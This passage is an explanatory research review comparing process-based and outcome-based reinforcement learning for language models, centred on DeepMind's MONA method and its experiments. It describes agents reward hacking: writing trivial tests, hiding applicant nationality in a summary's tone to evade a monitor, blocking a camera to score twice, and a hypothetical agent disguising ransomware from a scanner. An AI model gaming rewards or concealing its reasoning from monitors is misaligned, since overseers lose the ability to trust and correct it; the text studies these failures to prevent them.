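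Shao and colleagues' grader may have remained more reliable than R1's preference model because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and because the researchers kept retraining it on new proofs. Liu and colleagues report that language models that reason better also tend to judge better, especially in mathematics and code, so a model that gets better at writing proofs should also get better at grading them. It's less clear that producing more medical advice or fiction makes a model better at judging it.

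### What the graders judge

Graders differ in what they read and in what their scores reward, and these two things are easy to confuse.

| Reward | What the grader reads | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| R1's helpfulness reward | The text after the reasoning | The whole response |
| R1's safety reward | The reasoning and the text after it | The whole response |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | The response | The whole response |
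| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | The proof and the model's assessment of it | The proof and the assessment as wholes |
| Process reward model | The solution up to each step | Each step |

All but the last are outcome rewards that use a learned judge instead of an exact check. A rubric can require the response to show a calculation, as the bicarbonate rubric does, but the policy still gets one number for the finished text. Gunjal and colleagues call such scores "denser" than a pass-or-fail reward, meaning that they take more values. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same word to rubrics for training agents. A dense reward in this sense need not indicate which step deserved the credit.

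*DeepSeekMath-V2* comes closest to the original idea of process supervision, because its grader checks the whole argument for faults. This check addresses trace errors but not credit assignment. If a proof contains three correct lemmas and a fatal mistake, the lemmas get the same low score as the mistake. The grader often locates the mistake in its written analysis, but the reward uses only the score. Using the location too might help, as it did for Lightman and colleagues' reward models.

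R1's safety reward has a different drawback because it penalises harmful content in the reasoning as well as in the response. OpenAI now tells its developers to avoid this kind of pressure on the chain of thought.

However, some of these rewards are process-based in the safety literature's sense. The grader in the bicarbonate example judges the recommended dose before anyone knows whether the patient recovers, so the policy can't increase its reward by influencing what happens afterwards. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted their business adviser to learn from this kind of judgement. For a single piece of advice, the finished text is the only action. In a long project, the two senses differ again, because a rubric applied to the final report rewards every earlier action that helped to produce a high mark, including any that misled the grader.

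Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with plain ratings and with imitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared weak graders with strong ones, and Shao and colleagues compared their model with other companies' models. None of the three projects trained one policy on judgements of steps and another on judgements of the finished work, so they can't show which would produce better advice or proofs. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* trained agents with step rewards, but derived them from comparisons of whole attempts rather than from an overseer's judgement of the steps.

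The rubric experiments also used fairly short tasks. Gunjal and colleagues gave their policy 3,584 tokens (a few pages of text) for the question and response combined, and left tool use and other agent tasks to future research.

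## Whether process-based training can compete

After R1, it was easy to conclude that process-based training had lost. The argument rests on three premises:

1. In mathematics and code, outcome rewards beat process reward models (PRMs).
2. PRMs are a fair test of process-based objectives.
3. Mathematics and code are a fair sample of the work people want AI systems to do.

If all of these hold, process-based objectives can't compete. Their safety benefit is that an agent gains nothing from the later results of gathering resources or misleading people, and a developer who wants that benefit would have to accept a weaker model.

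The claim about mathematics and code is roughly right, though "beat" is too strong. DeepSeek-AI and Moonshot AI built leading models without process reward models (PRMs), but neither company published a comparison at that scale, and in smaller experiments, adding step scores to answer checks often improved results a little. Much of the advantage of answer checks also came from their exactness. When a task has no answer key, a developer needs a learned judge to score either the steps or the finished work. Wang and colleagues trained better policies with a PRM than with a learned judge of final answers.

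### PRMs that reward steps for their results

In the safety literature, a process-based objective never rewards an action for what it leads to. Most reinforcement learning with PRMs breaks this rule in two ways, by scoring a step according to its results and by crediting it with rewards that arrive later.

A coding agent might write its own tests and then a program to pass them. To label the tests by rollouts, a completer writes eight programs for each set of tests. If three of the eight pass a thorough set, while all eight pass a set that tries only an empty list, the soft labels are 0.375 for the thorough set and 1 for the useless one. A PRM trained on these labels would push the agent towards useless tests, because they make its programs more likely to earn the outcome reward. A person who read both sets would prefer the thorough one. Progress rewards and PRIME's token rewards have the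 same problem, since both come from outcomes.

PRMs trained on human labels come closer to the safety proposal. But researchers usually add up the step scores, so an early step also gets credit for every high score it makes possible in later steps.

| Policy trained with | What a step's own score measures | Credit for later rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks (R1-Zero) | No step score | Yes, the final answer |
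| PRM from rollouts (Wang and colleagues) | Chance of reaching the right answer | Yes, later step scores |
| PRM from human labels (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether people would accept the step | Yes, through the worst score in the solution |
| PRM from human labels (Uesato and colleagues) | Whether people would accept the step | No |

Only the 2022 policy in the last row was trained on something close to a process-based objective, and it performed fairly well. On final answers, it scored a little below the policy trained on ORM scores, and slightly above the one trained on checked answers when each gave a single answer. Its objective wasn't purely process-based, because its PRM started out as an ORM. A single study of grade-school arithmetic can't establish that process-based objectives compete in general, but this one gives no evidence that they can't.

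The mistake is easy to make because the meaning of "process supervision" has changed. David Lindner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said on an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025) that some people originally used the term for training in which no action gets credit for later rewards. People then increasingly used it for any step-level feedback, usually with the algorithm still maximising the sum of rewards. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, a sceptical essay on the original idea, says its author needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Holden Karnofsky, who had got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano, meant by it.

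Like training with a PRM, a process-based objective depends on a judge that a policy can learn to fool. If each step earned only its own score, the padding that ruined Gao, Xu and colleagues' policies would no longer accumulate reward. But a policy would still earn more for writing "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, than for a real calculation scored at 0.90. The judge has to assess how much a step helps, which is harder than assessing whether it contains a mistake.

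### Why long tasks are different

Mathematics with an answer key is close to the worst place to look for the benefits of process-based training. In the milk problem, the policy writes a few lines, a program compares its answer with 616, and the attempt ends. The policy can't acquire money, influence anyone, or prepare for a later attempt. About the worst it can do is reach 616 by bad reasoning. A process-based objective therefore has little to protect against, and the answer check is already as good as a check can be.

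When an agent has weeks to run a business, rewarding it for profit can reinforce dozens of preparatory steps that each look minor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money by controlling a computer. It discovers that it can open email accounts and send ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A basic scanner on outgoing code would catch this. But if developers also penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, while still rewarding profit, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

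Coding includes both kinds of task. A contest problem is nearly as confined as the milk problem, but by 2026 coding agents were working for days on computers connected to other systems, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Success on contest problems is weak evidence of which reward is wiser for agents like these.

Long tasks also weaken the practical case for outcome rewards. If a project takes a 40-hour week, an agent trained on outcomes gets one reward a week, while an overseer who judges each hour's work provides 40. Lindner described the natural use of process-based training as letting an agent act for an hour and then asking whether its approach is good, instead of letting it act for a day and grading the result. Those hourly judgements cost more than running a test suite, and some will be wrong, but process-based training can compete more easily when the alternative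 is a slow and vague judgement at the end.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to apply the safety proposal directly to reinforcement learning. They wanted to prevent an agent from learning harmful plans even when the overseer can't recognise the harm.

An ordinary agent in situation s_i learns to choose the action a_i that maximises

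$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum is everything the agent expects to earn afterwards, up to the last step T, with γ discounting distant rewards. MONA replaces that sum with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Although training doesn't credit an action for later rewards, an agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

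The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. The agent that writes its own tests is an example. Farquhar and colleagues gave the tests a tenth of the weight they gave the program, and the other numbers here are illustrative.

| Tests the agent writes | Judge's score for the tests | Share of tests the program passes | Ordinary reward for the whole attempt | MONA reward for writing the tests |
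|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. Under MONA, the agent's choice of tests earns only the judge's score, so thorough tests score slightly higher. This works even if the judge doesn't understand the trick, as long as it rates the preparation for it slightly below honest work.

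Filan questioned Lindner about that margin. The judge was told to assess only whether tests were valid and correct, and a trivial test can be both. If the two sets of tests scored the same, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either, and the result would depend on what the model already tended to write. Lindner thought that the judge, a language model, also favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to. He considered this realistic, since a person would find ten nearly identical tests odd even without guessing their purpose. The researchers didn't try a judge that scored correctness alone, so MONA's success here depends partly on a judge that favours comprehensive tests.

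Farquhar and colleagues also proved a result about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each action to the situations and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Such paths run through every later situation and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but stop at the current situation and reward in MONA.

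MONA doesn't address flattery or programs that hard-code the expected outputs, because the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model might have picked up a habit of cheating elsewhere, or the first step of a cheat might look good for unrelated reasons.

### Hacks that ordinary training learned

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same scores for each step. They differed only in whether the algorithm credited the first step with the reward for the second.

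In one experiment, the agent wrote tests and then a program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that returned that answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. These results held over ten training runs of each method.

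The setting was rather contrived. The model was already too good for training to improve, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. In early versions, the model tried to cheat so rarely that both methods trained safe policies.

In the other, the agent decided on invented loan applications. It first rewrote each one without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

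The ordinarily trained agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, leaving $355 a year. The summary presented a very low ratio of debt to income as a strength when the applicant was Welsh, but presented the small amount of money left over as a risk when the researchers changed only the nationality, to English. Such swaps greatly reduced the ordinary agent's accuracy but did not change the MONA agent's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

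Camera Dropbox, the last setting, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent is meant to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with another box and then deliver two. Each delivery earns 1 and each move loses 0.01, so a second delivery makes up for 100 extra moves, and an episode lasts at most 50. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan a few steps ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a planning length at which it did the intended task without blocking the camera.

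A third experiment with language models had no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, in one case signaling with an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01, but they always returned to ordinary bidding, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

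### Approval that depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues specify that approval shouldn't be based on the observed results of an action. They say this excludes Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, among other methods, and one of their experiments shows why.

In one experiment, the loan task stayed the same but the approval came from a different source. A frozen copy of the agent read each rewritten application and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent being trained still got no credit for its own later steps, but it cheated anyway by conveying the nationality through the tone of the summary, which steered the frozen copy towards the right answer. The approval here is essentially a rollout label, with the frozen copy as the completer. The result is therefore direct evidence, though from only one artificial task, that scoring steps by rollouts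 brings back the behaviour that process-based objectives are supposed to prevent.

The paper ranks ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent continues | The overseer may be mistaken or misled |
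| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that cheating produces it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Observes the real result | Identical to ordinary training |

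Better foresight doesn't always make approval safer, as the prediction market shows. Filan argued that approval is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or foresees it and understands that cheating will produce it. Approval is dangerous when the overseer can tell that a plan will score well but not why. For instance, if an agent proposes to set up a company, an overseer might correctly predict large profits and miss the fraud behind them. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it unlikely if the overseer is a person who imagines the plan step by step.

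*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the main follow-up on this question so far, first confirmed the original contrast using data that the DeepMind team had released. With a neural-network policy, ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaving as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Because these numbers come from the released data, they aren't an independent replication.

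Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One model estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what it was meant to do in only 11.9% of episodes. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have had time to learn. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that rarely delivers one box has few opportunities to deliver two. And because one of Heath's models was trained to recognise cheating, the experiment doesn't test MONA's central claim, that it protects against hacks the overseer can't recognise.

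### What MONA costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, because ordinary training maximises that reward and MONA doesn't. If the reward measures quality badly, as in the coding task, MONA's work can be better despite its lower score, but if the measurement is accurate, the lower score means worse work. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 match. In the second game it played "Move 37", which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved of it.

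A MONA agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent improves on the expert because recognising a good move is easier than thinking of one. A chess player may overlook a strong move but see, once someone plays it, that the new position is easier to win. Lindner made the same point about research: he often recognises a student's proposal as a great idea that he wouldn't have come up with himself. The theorem assumes that the expert's estimates are accurate, though, and doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

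Filan proposed an experiment that could answer this question, which was to train a Go program using approval based on a good amateur's judgements, then measure how far it surpassed that amateur. Go has an exact measure of success, so the experiment would show how much performance MONA loses with overseers of each skill level. Lindner liked the idea, and Filan thought an enterprising graduate student could do it.

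The largest gap in the evidence is a realistic test. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped to produce one but hadn't. When the project began, language-model agents were too weak to explore sensible strategies in complex environments, so reinforcement learning had few good strategies to reinforce. He expected such a test to be much easier by 2025. He also said that MONA had used its data more efficiently in some experiments, because the agent found good first steps sooner and explored from there. But collecting the approvals is expensive, and he thought it too early to say how efficient the method is.

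Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring first and to reserve MONA for agents whose cheating people can no longer detect, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failure is unacceptable.

### Whether developers would choose it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, started a public argument among AI safety researchers about what had happened to process-based training. One researcher recalled that it had been the consensus choice a few years earlier. He thought it had fallen out of favor mainly because outcome-based training worked better, so it no longer made much sense to advocate it. He added that the feared side effects of outcome-based training had been milder than expected, since models' reasoning was still mostly readable and often revealed their cheating. He concluded that developers will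 ignore a limit set for safety if doing so makes models more capable or poses no immediate danger.

One of MONA's developers disagreed with both the history and the conclusion. He remembered perhaps five or ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands of employees, who favoured process-based training for safety reasons. He had never objected to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable results. He cared about long, loosely specified tasks, where he considered the question unsettled because reasoning models had existed for only about a year. He conceded that there were signs that developers were still using outcome rewards on those tasks too.

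A third participant expected process-based training to be uncompetitive and thought mixing it with outcome rewards would be worse than using either alone. He mentioned this in passing and gave no argument.

The developer's reply seems right about the evidence. The case that process-based training is uncompetitive came from reasoning models trained on short, checkable problems, and nobody in the exchange cited a comparison on long tasks. But developers don't wait for a controlled comparison before choosing a method. They choose the one that already works, so a method without a realistic demonstration starts at a disadvantage.

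Training close to MONA is already standard for single responses. Lindner pointed out that developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of one response at a time, with no credit for what happens later in the conversation. Rubric rewards for a single response work the same way. The dispute is therefore about agents that take many actions.

One of MONA's developers has suggested training a computer-using agent by judging blocks of perhaps 100 clicks and keystrokes, with the overseer seeing each block's immediate result but not the eventual one. A sceptic worried that the agent would learn to please the judge without getting anything done. The developer replied that later steps would mostly correct mistakes. If the task is to book a table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the restaurant's menu, the overseer can still approve going back and clicking the booking link. The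 agent might be inefficient, but it wouldn't be useless. This is plausible for booking a table, but less reassuring for tasks in which the overseer can't tell from the next screen that anything went wrong.

Critics have also asked why a developer would pay for protection from problems it can't see. One argued that the AI systems most likely to speed up safety research probably won't have long-term hacks that go unseen, so the money would be better spent on weaker models or tighter controls. A MONA developer replied with the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The company blames the resulting failures on bad luck. If it tried MONA, it might notice that the new agent's code caused fewer bugs and adopt the method for that reason alone. He added that the first attempt at MONA will probably go badly, so the method won't be ready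 for a company that waits until hacking is a serious problem.

As in that example, MONA could win on quality, but only on a task where the measured reward is misleading enough to damage the product and overseers can judge the steps reasonably well. Reward hacking became a much more visible problem for developers in 2026, which strengthens the case for trying MONA. However, no published experiment has established whether long-range credit for outcomes caused that year's incidents.

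### Judging actions without reading the reasoning

Some researchers preferred outcome rewards for safety reasons. According to one of MONA's developers, many people at OpenAI explicitly wanted to avoid process-based training because it would put pressure on the chain of thought. The experiment by Baker and colleagues later gave this view good support, because penalizing a model for stating bad intentions taught it to stop stating them.

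Advocates of process-based objectives didn't want an agent to be rewarded for the distant results of its actions, while the OpenAI researchers didn't want it to be rewarded for making its reasoning look good. A developer can avoid both by having the overseer judge each action, and any explanation the agent writes for the overseer, without seeing the chain of thought. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent explain an action before the overseer approves it, but they warn that this makes it easier for the agent to mislead the overseer within a single step.

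However, leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, and encoded it in the tone of the summary instead. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to show bias even before this training, and that hiding the information was easier to learn than overcoming the reluctance. The reward for correct decisions was enough to produce hidden reasoning, without any penalty for open reasoning. But the agent's next step had to use the summary, so the result may not carry over to a private chain of thought.

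### Process-based training as distillation

A 2023 discussion suggests that process-based training might compete in a more modest role. One AI safety researcher had proposed getting more capable systems by letting models reason at length and divide up problems, without reinforcement learning over long tasks. Another agreed that this was safer but doubted that it would be competitive by itself. The second researcher's plan was to use the slow, careful reasoning to produce better decisions, then train the model to make those decisions directly. This is a form of distillation in which the model learns from decisions it made with more time and help.

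The model could learn by imitating the careful decisions, but he expected imitation to impair performance and introduce odd artefacts. Instead, he would let the model propose its own actions and would reward each one based on the overseer's evaluation, perhaps after a debate between AI assistants, and never on its results. He thought this was about as safe as imitation and guessed that it would cut the risk of being fatally uncompetitive by about 30%. He still thought there was a good chance that it would fall short and that developers would need to carefully add outcome rewards.

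The other researcher objected that actions also have consequences within a conversation with overseers. Training can teach an agent to win over a large group of people and AI assistants if that is how its actions earn reward. He thought short-sighted training within that conversation would be enough to prevent catastrophe, but didn't know how short-sighted it had to be.

On-policy distillation has since become a working example of something similar to process-based training. The teacher scores each token the student writes without checking the final answer. If the algorithm credits each token only with its own score, the student has no incentive to choose tokens that raise later scores. Distillation can compete with outcome-based training for small models. DeepSeek-AI's 32-billion-parameter model performed better when trained to imitate R1 than when trained with rewards for correct answers.

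But R1 had learned from outcomes, so any bad habits that outcome rewards had taught it could pass to the student. The 2023 proposal avoids this only if the teacher gets its extra ability from longer thought and better oversight. The published experiments haven't tested whether those would improve the model enough over repeated rounds to keep up with one trained on outcomes.
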